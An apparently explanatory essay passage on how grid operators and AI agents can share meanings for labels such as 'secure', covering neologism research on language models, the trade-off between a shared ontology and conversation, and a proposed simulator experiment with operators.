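If operators learned a new pattern from an agent, they would need a way to refer to it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining words for such concepts, and for human concepts that machines do not share. They accept that existing words may be able to describe a concept at length, but argue that a short new word is easier to reuse and combine with others. A new word also discourages people from assuming that a machine's category matches a familiar one. For example, if the screen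 labelled an agent's category "secure-A" instead of "secure", an operator would be more likely to ask how the two differed.

The researchers tried the idea on a language model. They added a word to its vocabulary and adjusted only the numbers representing it until the model responded to the word as their examples required. One such word stood for variety. Without it, the model nearly always chose 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of finding a randomly chosen target. Adding the word to the request made the guesses much more varied.

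A word can control a machine without people understanding it. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked a model to explain new words it had learned, then replaced each word with the model's explanation and measured whether the explanation had the same effect. On average, the new words produced 92% of the intended change in the model's answers, and the explanations produced 83%. But for a word that made the model use "like" more often, the explanation produced only 32%.

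The model also gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that meant a one-sentence answer. Asking for a "lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and had a similar effect on a different model. Few people would guess that "lack" means "short", and in a control room, a word with such a hidden meaning could make an assistant do something the operator never intended.

The replacement test could be adapted for grids. Developers could give operators an agent's explanation of a category and ask them to sort 50 situations, half of which belong to it. If the operators agreed with the agent on 45, the explanation would have conveyed most of the category's meaning. Agreement on only 25 would be no better than guessing.

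### Where the positions part

In all these approaches, the operator and the AI must be able to refer to the same line, limit and action. The CIM already provides much of what they need to do this. The disagreement is about how much more people should define in advance, which depends on three questions about control rooms.

The choice between a shared ontology and conversation depends partly on whether designers can foresee the misunderstandings. If most of them involve a few words, such as "secure", "available" and "out of service", written definitions take little effort and are effective. If they come from unusual combinations of circumstances, the ontology will often lack the category that operators need, and conversation will work better.

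The need for a shared ontology also depends on how much time operators have. They can discuss what a label means while planning the evening, but not when they have two minutes left to act. Definitions and displays are better suited to emergencies because most of the effort they require is done beforehand.

Human categories are enough to describe what AI agents do if the agents find good actions mainly by searching familiar options faster, rather than by using patterns that nobody has named. The L2RPN results so far suggest that agents mainly search faster, since short lists of actions and fast simulation accounted for much of the success of several leading agents. If future agents discover more unnamed patterns, operators will need examples and perhaps new words, because an ontology written in advance can't include concepts that people don't yet have.

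Some useful tools do not seem to need a full shared ontology. TenneT's operators could use GridOptions by reading loads and counts from a table, although their test included no misleading labels. The case for written definitions is much stronger for the few words that cause an assistant to recommend, block or carry out an action. A TSO could define those words, use the CIM for equipment and show physical limits on a display, without formalising everything operators know.

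### An experiment with operators

Researchers could compare the approaches by giving 40 operators from several TSOs five versions of an assistant in a simulator. One version would show only labels such as "secure". The others would add written definitions, a display of physical limits, the ability to discuss a label, or a translator trained on operators' own labels. Each operator would use every version in three kinds of situation:

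| Situation | Time to decide | Version that should do best |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's test ignores a temporary limit | 2 minutes | Written definitions, if designers can foresee the problem |
| A new battery can relieve a line for ten minutes, which no definition covers | 15 minutes | Conversation, if operators notice the ambiguity |
| A heatwave makes lines overheat sooner than the 20-minute rule assumes | 15 minutes | The display of physical limits |

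The translator should do well in the first situation if its training included similar cases, and badly in the second. If written definitions worked best in all three situations, the case for a larger ontology would be much stronger. If conversation also worked best with two minutes left, the objection about time would be much weaker.

Operators who learned what "secure" meant in one version would remember it in the next. The researchers would therefore need five agents with different definitions, and would need to vary which agent they paired with each version. They should score whether operators made the right decision and ask them to predict how the agent would label new situations. The predictions are needed because an operator can make the right decision while ignoring the agent, but must understand its labels to predict them reliably.

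Each operator would make 15 decisions, for a total of 600, with 40 for each pairing of version and situation. If operators were right 70% of the time in one pairing, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the experiment could detect only large differences.

A second part could test whether operators can learn an unnamed concept from examples, using the comparison group that the chess study lacked. Half of the operators would study an agent's plans that shared an unfamiliar switching pattern, and the other half would study equally good plans chosen at random. Both groups would then work on new cases where the pattern helps. The researchers could also give half of each group a name for what they had studied, to test whether a name helps beyond the examples alone.
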